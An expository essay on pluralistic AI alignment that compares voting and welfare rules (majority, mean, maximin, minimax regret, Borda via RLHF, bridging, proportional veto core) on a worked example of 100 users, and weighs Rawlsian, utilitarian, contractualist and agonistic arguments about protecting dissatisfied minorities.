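# Should AI answers aim for broad acceptability or majority preference?

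## Majority, average and broadest acceptance as different targets

Pluralistic alignment research tries to design AI systems for people whose values differ, without treating their disagreement as noise. People who ask a chatbot about abortion, gun control or immigration disagree about what a good reply would be, yet the developer has to train the chatbot towards some reply. The target could be the reply that most people prefer, the one with the highest average approval, or the one that would be unacceptable to the fewest people or to no group. On many questions, the same reply meets all three targets. Where they differ, the choice of target determines how far a minority's objection can outweigh a majority's preference.

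A developer can aim for broad acceptability in several ways. One is to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied people. Another is to give minorities a limited veto, as in the proportional veto core, which is the set of options that remain when each coalition can block a share of options proportional to its size. A third, called bridging, is to favour content approved by people who usually disagree.

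### How many ratings become one reward

The best-known way to train a language model to give answers people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict how often raters prefer one answer to the other. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

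The middle step discards information about disagreement, because the reward model stores only one number for each answer and nothing about who liked it. If 55 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, the formula gives a reward gap of about 0.2. The gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards the first answer, or 55 percent love that answer and 45 percent find it offensive. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that this treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a common truth, and that the final step can magnify a small gap. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. With β at 10, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the favoured answer's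 probability, relative to the other's, by more than seven.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some disagreements don't need to be resolved, because a system that knows its users can give terse replies to those who like them and long replies to others. This personalisation doesn't work in a few recurring situations. A default reply goes to people the system knows nothing about. Several people may have to sign the same document. Every reader of a social media post sees the same public note beneath it. The rules that govern a model's behaviour, including how far users may customise it, apply to all users.

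OpenAI said in 2025 that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, which is why it invests in personalisation, but that a model's defaults are powerful and should reflect a wide range of perspectives. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within boundaries set by platform-level rules. Personalisation therefore reduces the number of cases in which one answer must serve everyone, but somebody still has to choose the defaults and the boundaries.

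Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) also argue for a common answer where separate ones would be possible. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, they prefer one AI information source that everyone trusts to several conflicting sources, each trusted by one camp. They claim that a society needs some widely used models that opposing sides both trust, but they do not want every AI system to be neutral and see good arguments for systems built for advocacy.

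The vocabulary for these choices owes much to Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposed roadmap to pluralistic alignment that distinguished three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
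- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a given perspective when a user asks for it.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets as an illustration. An Overton pluralistic reply presents the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping the present access. A steerable model asked to prioritise people with limited mobility reasons consistently from that priority. A distributional model favours expansion in half of its replies if half of the population does.

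Each form has a weakness that its proposers recognised. An Overton pluralistic model can create false balance if its window of reasonable views is badly drawn, and a steerable one can reduce groups to stereotypes. A distributional model repeats common opinions more often than rare ones, even when the common ones are harmful. None of the three is the same as broad acceptability. A survey of all reasonable views may irritate everybody, and some users will reject any single answer from a model that matches the population's opinions. Wu and Bodhwani explicitly distinguish optimising for one broadly acceptable response from representing the range and prevalence of people's preferences. In the 2024 scheme, broad acceptability belongs with what Sorensen and colleagues called jury-pluralistic benchmarks. These tests model each member of a "jury" separately and combine their scores with an explicit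 formula, which determines whose dissatisfaction matters most.

### One hundred users and three answers

A small example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose 100 users are split into group A with 55 members, B with 30 and C with 15. A model could give answer P, Q or R. Each user gives each answer an approval score from 0 (wholly unacceptable) to 1 (wholly acceptable), and members of the same group give the same scores. Researchers can get such scores from ordinary surveys. Stray and colleagues, for example, ask people whether they approve of an AI response and convert the five possible replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

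| Answer | A (55 users) | B (30 users) | C (15 users) | Mean over users | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A majoritarian rule is a voting rule under which an option that a majority prefers to every other option always wins. The 55 members of A prefer P to both alternatives, so P wins, and it would still win if B and C gave it a score of zero.

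The *mean objective*, the utilitarian rule, selects the answer with the highest average score over all users, which is Q. Moving from P to Q lowers the score of each member of A by 0.2, a total of 11 points, and raises the combined score of B and C by 18 points.

*Maximin*, the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule, selects the answer whose lowest score is highest. Here that is R, which nobody rates below 0.5. But R has the worst average of the three, and 85 of the 100 users prefer Q to it. Maximin also considers only the lowest score. If a fourth answer scored 0.8 with A and 0.5 with B and C, maximin would rate it no better than R, even though some users gain and nobody loses. A refinement called leximin avoids this by comparing the next-lowest scores whenever the lowest are equal.

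*Minimax regret* measures each group's loss relative to its favourite answer and selects the answer whose largest loss is smallest. The favourites score 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. The losses under Q are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, while the largest loss is B's 0.5 under P and A's 0.4 under R, so minimax regret selects Q. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups (2024)* describes the same contrast in training machine learning models for subgroups. The more familiar method minimises the worst group's error, while the regret method first subtracts the error that the group would have under the best model for it. The subtraction matters when a group is hard to please. If some users rated every answer between 0.10 and 0.12, their tiny preferences would determine everyone's answer under maximin, but their regret could never exceed 0.02.

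Regret has its own defect because it depends on the list of candidates. If we add an answer S that C rates 1 and everybody else rates 0, no rule here selects S, but C's favourite now scores 1 and C's loss under Q rises to 0.7. Minimax regret therefore switches from Q to R, whose largest loss is 0.5. Adding S does not change the choice under the mean objective or maximin. This dependence matters in practice for a language model, which can generate candidates without limit, because someone must decide which conceivable answers count as a group's favourite.

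### What RLHF would select

In its idealised form, RLHF learns rewards that rank answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn candidate. This rule differs from majority voting, even though raters vote between pairs of answers. Halpern and colleagues set out the result as a theorem, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted rate of winning comparisons equals its actual rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted rate, so the rewards put answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

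In the example, P beats each of the other answers with 55 percent of users, so its Borda score is 0.55. Q gets 45 percent against P and 85 percent against R, for an average of 0.65, and R scores 0.30. Idealised RLHF therefore selects Q. However, developers often reduce the ratings for each pair to a single majority label before training, which means answers are ranked by how many pairwise contests they win. P wins both of its contests, so this method selects the majority's choice, P, instead of the compromise, Q.

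Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects, but this is only a tendency. Group C gives the winner, Q, only 0.3, while R, the one answer that every group rates as middling or better, comes last. The winner also depends on which candidates the raters see. If answers like R make up less than a seventh of the candidates, Q wins too few comparisons against them to stay ahead of P, even though no user has changed their mind. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences amounts to a voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

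### A family of rules between the mean and maximin

The mean objective and maximin are the two ends of a continuous family. A *social welfare function* is a formula that turns many people's scores into one score for the group. The isoelastic family of such functions has a single parameter, α, which measures aversion to inequality. For scores u₁ to uₙ,

W = ( (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

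At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean. At α = 1 the formula is undefined and is replaced by the n-th root of the product of all the scores, which economists call Nash welfare. As α grows, low scores get more weight, and at infinity only the lowest score counts. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) uses this family to choose among group statements drafted by a language model. Other work writes the family as the "power mean" with exponent p = 1 − α and also allows negative α, which gives high scores more weight. *Optimal Voting* (2026) includes the extreme at which only the highest score counts, mainly as a special case representing unfairness.

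Varying α in this family shows how averse to inequality a developer must be to reject the answer with the highest average. For the 100 users, Q scores 0.67 at α = 0, 0.64 at α = 1 and 0.60 at α = 2, while R stays at 0.50. R overtakes Q only when α passes roughly 4.1. P's score drops quickly, from 0.60 at α = 0 to 0.47 at α = 1. A developer with a mild concern for dissatisfied users can therefore reject P, the majority's favourite, but needs a strong concern to prefer R to Q.

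### Comparing one person's score with another's

All these calculations treat a 0.3 from one user as meaning the same as a 0.3 from another. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this "for simplicity", and Sorensen and colleagues warn that reported values may not share a scale. Majority voting and the Borda score avoid the problem because they use only the order in which each person ranks the answers. The problem affects the mean objective, maximin and minimax regret in different ways.

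The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates comparisons of level (whether one person is at least as satisfied as another) from comparisons of units (whether one person's gain is twice another's). Maximin requires comparable levels. Suppose that C's members mark severely, and their true approval is 0.3 higher than they report. Q's lowest score is then 0.6, and maximin selects Q instead of R. This correction doesn't affect the choice under the mean objective or minimax regret, since it raises all of C's scores equally. Those two rules require comparable units. If a point from B or C stood for only half as much approval as a point from A, the mean objective would select P. The rules strictly between the mean and the product require a common scale with a common zero. The product doesn't require common units, because multiplying one person's scores by a constant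 multiplies every answer's product by the same factor, but it does require everyone's zero to mean the same thing.

An obvious remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that their favourite answer gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. In the example, this changes the maximin answer from R to Q, because R is A's least favourite and now gets a 0 from A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modest eater who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. Placing both at the same maximum may make their satisfaction measurable, but it is not obviously fair to the modest eater.

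A less demanding approach is to count the users who find each answer unacceptable. This requires users to agree only on where acceptability begins. If the threshold is 0.4, P is unacceptable to 45 users, Q to 15 and R to none. If the threshold is 0.2, P is unacceptable to 15 users, while Q and R tie at none.

Discarding comparisons between people altogether makes it hard to combine their preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of building a group ranking from individual rankings alone can meet a short list of mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to allow some comparison between people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is more sceptical about building AI on aggregate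 preferences, and identifies incomparability as an especially hard problem for the utilitarian version of that approach.

### People or groups

Another choice is whether the n in the formula counts people or groups. *Learning Social Welfare Functions (2024)* studies a weighted form of the same family, which can express either choice. Counting people gives A, B and C weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, while counting groups gives each a third. Under equal weights, P's mean drops from 0.60 to 0.43, below R's, and R overtakes Q at an α just under 2 instead of 4.1. The fifteen people in C then have as much influence as the fifty-five in A, which some will see as protecting a minority and others as violating equal treatment.

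Maximin has no such weights, but its choice can depend on whether it compares group averages or individual ratings. Suppose one member of C rates R at 0.1 and the others rate it slightly above 0.5, so that C's average is unchanged. Maximin still selects R when applied to groups, but it selects Q, whose lowest score is 0.3, when applied to individuals. Averages hide such differences at every scale. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which one of two equal-sized groups chooses an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities matches the whole population perfectly but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. Averaging over smaller groups hides less, but each group contains fewer respondents, so the estimates are less certain.

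Bridging depends centrally on how people are grouped. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use the word for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, and they reject the idea that this means making everyone believe the same things. Engineers usually measure bridging as diverse approval, ranking items by how well they do among people who would normally disagree. The simplest formula gives each statement the lowest rate of agreement it receives in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It is maximin with groups as the units and yes-or-no votes as the scores. Such votes don't record how strongly people agree, so the result can depend on how highly users must rate a statement before they say yes. R wins unanimous agreement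 in all three groups if users say yes to anything they rate at 0.5 or more, but gets no yes votes if they require at least 0.6.

The groups can come from a list drawn up in advance, such as nationality or age, or from patterns in the votes themselves, as on Community Notes, the X feature that adds user-written context to posts. Konya and colleagues found that when they divided people by age, gender, religiosity and more at once, one low and possibly mistaken estimate for a single subgroup could exclude a statement that had support across the division that mattered, so they added a second measure to catch such statements. Using fewer groups avoids some of this risk but leaves people out. Stray and colleagues work mainly with two opposing sides and look for maximum equal approval, meaning the most evenly approved answer among those that cannot gain approval from one side without losing it from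 the other. If A and B are the recognised sides of the dispute, Q is the bridging answer because it has more approval than R from both, with at least 0.7 from each. If C also counts as a side, maximin over the groups selects R.

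## Moral arguments for and against protecting the least satisfied

Maximin, minimax regret and bridging can all let a small dissatisfied group outweigh a larger satisfied one. Philosophers have long argued over when this is fair, though mostly with constitutions, taxes and medical care in mind. The best-known defence of prioritising the worst-off is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

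Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, social position or moral beliefs. He held that whatever they agreed on behind this *veil of ignorance* would be fair, because nobody could shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that they would put equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second, followed by the *difference principle*, which permits inequalities in goods such as income only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

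People who applied maximin to their own prospects, judging each society by its worst position, would arrive at the difference principle. Rawls thought maximin made sense under three conditions: the choosers have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and the other options could have intolerable results. People choosing a constitution might meet all three, since they could turn out to be slaves. The conditions fit a chatbot's answers poorly. Surveys can estimate how many people hold each view, users care whether an answer is good or merely tolerable, and a disagreeable answer rarely has intolerable results.

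The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a chooser with an equal chance, 1/n, of becoming each of the n members of society. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which here is the average utility of all members, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. Rawls objected to using probabilities that rest on no empirical evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid them, because a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst position were certain or nearly so. In the earlier example, group C has 15 of the 100 users, but a chooser who maximises expected approval would prefer R to Q only if they put their chance of landing in C above 54 percent.

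Harsanyi's argument does not justify averaging survey scores, however. His utilities measure how much people value an outcome by the risks they would take to get it, which a five-point approval scale does not measure. People behind the veil might give up much expected approval to avoid an answer they found wholly unacceptable. Low scores would then deserve extra weight even on Harsanyi's theory, and the parameter α in the isoelastic family would describe how cautious people are about their own prospects.

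Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi built different moral ideals into the veil of ignorance, and that neither made a technical mistake about rational choice. Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity between people as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal standpoint from which to add up everyone's utilities.

Experiments can show what people choose when they don't know their position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a tree-harvesting task. Each participant belonged to a group of four, whose other members were in fact bots. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-placed members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant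 helping the best-placed. In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-placed were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among people who did not yet know their field as among those who did. In the fifth, the researchers labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant difference.

The participants' reasons fit neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's picture of a self-interested chooser facing a gamble. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 percent for their attitude to risk. Participants could not choose a mixed rule, such as a guaranteed minimum followed by maximisation, which had won support in earlier experiments. They were also dividing a harvest that earned them money rather than rating AI answers. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence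 can inform the moral question but cannot settle it.

### Large losses for small gains

Harsanyi also argued against maximin with cases in which it seems plainly wrong. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thought common sense favours the patient who would benefit more. In another case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive gifted students of the higher education they badly want. Maximin requires paying for the treatment, however many students lose their education.

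Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing a society, not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". He pointed out that the same problem arises when a health service decides whether several hundred thousand patients should get priority because they are the sickest or because they would benefit most. He also asked what number of people could mark the boundary between micro and macro cases.

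A chatbot's answer to one question is a micro case, so Rawls's defence puts it outside the scope of maximin. A default that shapes answers for hundreds of millions of people is closer to a macro case, but Harsanyi's enlarged examples apply there too. If that default were chosen by maximin, the hard-to-please users described earlier, who rate every answer between 0.10 and 0.12, could deprive everyone else of practical details about contraception, even if they were only one in a million.

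### From disadvantage to disapproval

Rawls identified the worst-off by their share of *primary goods*, not by how satisfied they are. Primary goods are things people need whatever their aims in life: liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and what he called the social bases of self-respect. A millionaire who hates every answer about taxation is not badly off in this sense. In his 1982 essay "Social unity and primary goods", Rawls held people responsible for their tastes, so the caviar lover of the earlier example has no claim to more resources than the modest eater.

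Work on AI often drops the distinction between disadvantage and disapproval. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses "Rawlsian" for a welfare function that depends only on the most dissenting participant's view. The function has the same mathematical form as Rawls's difference principle, but it is based on disapproval rather than disadvantage, so it needs a separate moral argument.

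Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has done much of the work of applying Rawls to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that runs part of the welfare state. They would probably want safety, and perhaps human control, across many kinds of AI. They might also insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. But in a global setting Gabriel takes these to be the world's worst-off people, and his argument concerns who gains from the technology, not who approves of its answers.

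A later essay, Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), comes closer to the missing argument. The difference principle applies to the *basic structure* of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions. Gabriel argues that AI now belongs to that structure where it helps to decide who gets bail, welfare or credit. Rawls gave two reasons for regulating an institution by principles of justice: it preserves fair background conditions over time, or it has profound effects on people's lives. Gabriel thinks search and recommendation systems probably have profound effects, because they influence what people believe, but is less sure that they preserve background conditions. Gabriel calls the attempt to extend the principles to such systems "somewhat inconclusive".

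Self-respect offers the most promising way to apply Rawls's difference principle to AI answers. Gabriel suggests that the principle may apply to any system that affects people's social standing and sense of self-worth. If a chatbot used by a billion people treated one religious minority's beliefs as ridiculous, it could damage that minority's self-respect, which Rawls counts as a primary good. This gives a developer reason to prevent demeaning answers, but not to maximise the lowest approval score, since people can strongly disapprove of an answer that treats them with complete respect. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a 2024 attempt to derive guidelines from Rawls, likewise starts by protecting people against a particular harm, forbidding AI systems to threaten anyone's basic liberties.

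### Comparing complaints one person at a time

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended minorities without relying on a veil of ignorance. In "Contractualism and utilitarianism", a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks any system of general rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. People raise complaints against a rule from their own position, and each complaint is compared with other individuals' complaints, never with their total. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined that a man called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that they must free him at once, however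 many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

This reasoning protects a minority when an answer seriously harms a few people and benefits others only trivially, as when a joke about the victims of a massacre amuses millions and torments the survivors. It does not lead to maximin, though, because a complaint depends partly on how much a person loses compared with the alternative, which makes Scanlon's test resemble minimax regret. In the example of the 100 users, members of B lose 0.3 if R replaces Q, while members of C lose only 0.2 if Q replaces R. Scanlon also considers how badly off a person already is, so C might still have the stronger complaint. When the complaints on each side are about equally strong, he allows the number of people on each side to break the tie. Many disputes over chatbot answers may be like this, since each side may be about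 equally annoyed by the other's preferred answer.

Under Scanlon's test, a complaint must also rest on a reason that anybody in the same position could give, such as that the answer misleads them, endangers them or expresses contempt for them. An approval score of 0.1 may reflect any of these reasons or none, and developers who collect only scores can't tell which.

### Rules that people with different outlooks can accept

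Rawls's later work starts from the fact that free people keep disagreeing about religion and morality however long they argue. He argued that institutions that coerce people therefore need a *public justification*, meaning reasons that citizens with different outlooks can all accept. Citizens may support the same rules for different reasons, which Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. Gabriel's leading candidate for an overlapping consensus that could govern AI is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights promote welfare.

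Gabriel argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. His case for seeking this kind of agreement therefore does not depend on moral scepticism. But agreement can be too vague to guide a system. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* cites a review by Jobin and colleagues, who found that 84 AI ethics documents converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. The documents differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them, and companies had written the largest share.

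Public justification applies more naturally to the rules for choosing answers than to the answers themselves. Everyone can accept majority voting on a question, including people who dislike the result. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) gives the example of a referendum on whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for a transplant. After a public debate and a vote, the losers have a political reason to accept the policy even if they still think it wrong. They would have no such reason if a company trained a model on thousands of people's judgements about transplant cases, because those people could not know what policy the model would learn or how their judgements affected it. Schuster and Kilov make the same objection to RLHF. On this view, a transparent majority vote may be more legitimate than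 an opaque method whose answers offend fewer people.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) also hold that developers should align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. This leaves open whether a fair process would choose broad acceptability. Stray and colleagues cite the veil of ignorance to support their target, maximum equal approval, because that target treats both sides of a dispute symmetrically. But maximising the average score is symmetrical too, because it gives every person's score the same weight, and Harsanyi derived it from his own version of the veil. Symmetry therefore rules out favouring one side, but it doesn't settle the choice between equal approval and the highest average.

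### Holdouts and cruel objectors

Any rule that protects the least satisfied has to deal with people whom no answer satisfies. If one person gives every answer a score of zero, all the answers tie under maximin and the rule gives no guidance. Leximin can break the tie, but it doesn't help if that person gives one answer 0.05 and the rest zero, because that answer can then win even if everyone else prefers another. The person may be sincere or exaggerating to gain influence. Requiring unanimous consent is no better, and Schuster and Kilov note that it is hard to secure even among idealised people who are rational, informed and impartial.

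A cruel objector poses a different problem because this person can be satisfied, but only at someone else's expense. Some users may approve of an answer about immigration only if it insults immigrants. If they are the least satisfied group, maximin moves the answer towards the insult until another group becomes equally dissatisfied. The mean objective shares this problem to some extent, since it counts their pleasure like any other benefit. Harsanyi acknowledged this problem and, in the same 1982 volume as Scanlon's chapter, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum.

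The usual reply is that only reasonable objections count. Schuster and Kilov call a moral disagreement reasonable when the worldviews behind it are internally coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as freedom of thought, respect for individual rights and tolerance. This standard excludes the user who wants immigrants insulted and a holdout who rejects every answer for no reason, because a bare refusal expresses no coherent view.

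Somebody then has to decide which objections are reasonable, and that person holds much of the power that the rule was supposed to give to minorities. The definition is itself liberal, so the rule may ignore from the start the complaints of a religious traditionalist who rejects tolerance as an ideal. Writing the standard down does not remove the need for judgement, because general principles leave many particular cases open and people have to interpret them, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the principles should be chosen through a fair process of social deliberation. But the organisers of that process must decide whom to invite and which proposals to allow. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems use quick approximations to predict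 what the affected people would agree to, which would leave some of these judgements to the model.

Majority voting also needs gatekeepers, because someone decides who votes and on what, but more depends on them under maximin. If a developer dismissed group C's objections as unreasonable, maximin would switch from R to Q, while the choice under the mean objective would stay the same. The developer could limit this power by publishing a short list of excluded grounds, such as a wish to see others demeaned or stripped of their rights, and counting every other objection, wise or not. Some foolish objections would get through, so the developer would also need to limit how much others must give up to satisfy them.

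### Whether agreement is the right goal

All these arguments assume that, other things being equal, an answer is better if more people can accept it. Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, rejects that assumption for politics. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and related work, she argues that conflict between political values is permanent and that every apparent consensus excludes somebody. In her view, a democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for incompatible programmes but accept each other's right to do so. She argues that when mainstream politics hides the differences between those programmes, people look for conflict elsewhere, often in hostile forms of national or religious identity. If Mouffe is right, a chatbot that finds wording everyone can accept may conceal the choice that citizens have to make.

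The objection is strongest against a text written on behalf of a group, such as a joint statement on immigration that leaves out whatever its members dispute. It is weaker against an answer that sets out two opposing positions in terms their supporters recognise, which both sides may approve of because it keeps the conflict visible. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views in their most persuasive form. They also note that a mediator openly connected to one side can sometimes resolve a conflict, so neutrality isn't always necessary. Mouffe's followers could still object to a chatbot that ends every answer by calling the disagreement reasonable, since the two sides may also disagree about that.

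A second criticism draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whom advocates of consensus often cite. Habermas held that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discussion. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements that people will endorse, is named after him. Volpe (2025), as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), replies that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for rational discussion, not as a goal to steer it towards. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy of participants, who should be able to contest how others represent them.

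Giving a text a high score is different from agreeing with it because of reasons. A model can predict that everyone will endorse a statement before any of them has heard another's argument. To address this, Zaghouani proposes that the AI name the unresolved conflict of values in each draft, show which contributions led to which phrases, and let participants challenge the wording and veto the result. Volpe's criticism applies less strongly to an ordinary chatbot answer, because one person reads it alone and it doesn't claim to express a group's decision.

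### Disagreements about facts

The case for acceptability weakens when people disagree about facts. Schuster and Kilov point out that if two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it. No comparable test shows who is right about whether doctors should save the young before the old. A developer can therefore point to the biopsy when overriding a false belief about a mole, but overriding a moral objection imposes a view that the objector has no independent way to check.

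Majority opinion can be evidence about facts. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. The theorem does not support maximin or bridging, which can give the most mistaken group the greatest influence. If one group believes that a vaccine contains microchips, the answer that best satisfies both that group and everyone else is likely to be vague or false.

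Stray and colleagues therefore limit their target to disputes over values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, and exclude factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Questions often involve both. Support for a carbon tax, for example, depends partly on beliefs about how it would affect emissions and prices. A developer can first discard inaccurate answers and then choose the most acceptable of the rest. Values still matter in the second step, because two accurate answers can emphasise different facts. Approval scores also need careful interpretation at that step, because a low score may mean that an answer was unfair or that it contained an unwelcome truth.

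### What the moral arguments leave open

Philosophical argument can establish that answers should not be made less accurate to gain acceptance, that disapproving of an answer does not by itself make someone badly off in Rawls's sense, and that no defensible rule lets every objection block an answer. It has not settled how much extra weight a serious complaint from a few people should have against milder complaints from many.

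How much this matters in practice depends on how often the rules select different answers. Harsanyi thought that maximin and utilitarianism agree in most situations and that the exceptions count heavily against maximin. If a chatbot can usually find an answer that is close to the best on both the average and the lowest score, developers can often avoid choosing between the rules. Where it can't, they need to know how much protecting the dissatisfied minority would lower the majority's approval, and whether that minority feels demeaned or simply disagrees. Approval scores alone cannot confirm the argument that shared answers preserve trust between opposing sides, because it is a prediction about behaviour.

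## Theorems on what voting rules guarantee to minorities

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, can show what a voting rule guarantees to a minority whatever people's preferences are, but not how much weight the minority's objection deserves. No rule provides every desirable guarantee. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) used Arrow's theorem to reach this conclusion for RLHF, so a developer has to decide which guarantees matter most.

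### How a majority can override 45 percent

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose among its drafts, counts how many voters prefer each option to each other option. An option that beats all the others wins. If no option does, because the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of pairwise victories and selects the option with the strongest chains. In the example of the 100 users, P beats each of Q and R by 55 votes to 45, so the method selects P, the last choice of all 45 users in B and C.

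*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the Schulze rule a poor tool for finding common ground. Minority opinions may influence its winners on average, but it guarantees a minority nothing against a slim majority.

Whether a voting rule should choose the majority's favorite or an option more people can accept depends on the decision. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which 60 of 100 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If the options are presidents, there is a good case for *a*, because 60 percent of the public would constantly challenge *b*. If they are meeting times, *a* leaves the hall half empty, while most people can presumably attend at *b*. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely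 to stop the violence.

### The proportional veto core

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every coalition of voters the power to block a share of the options proportional to its size. Suppose there are n voters and m options. A coalition of k voters blocks option x if there is a set S of options such that

- every member of the coalition prefers every option in S to x, and
- |S|/m > 1 − k/n, where |S| is the number of options in S.

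The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. A coalition with 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if its members agree that more than 70 percent of the alternatives are better.

With P, Q and R weighted equally, a coalition can block the option its members all rank last if it includes more than a third of the users. B and C together make up 45 percent and all rank P last, so they can block P. A makes up 55 percent and ranks R last, so it can block R. To block Q, more than two thirds of the users would have to prefer the same other option to it. Only A, with 55 percent, prefers P to Q, and only C, with 15 percent, prefers R to Q, so no coalition can block Q, and it is the only option in the core.

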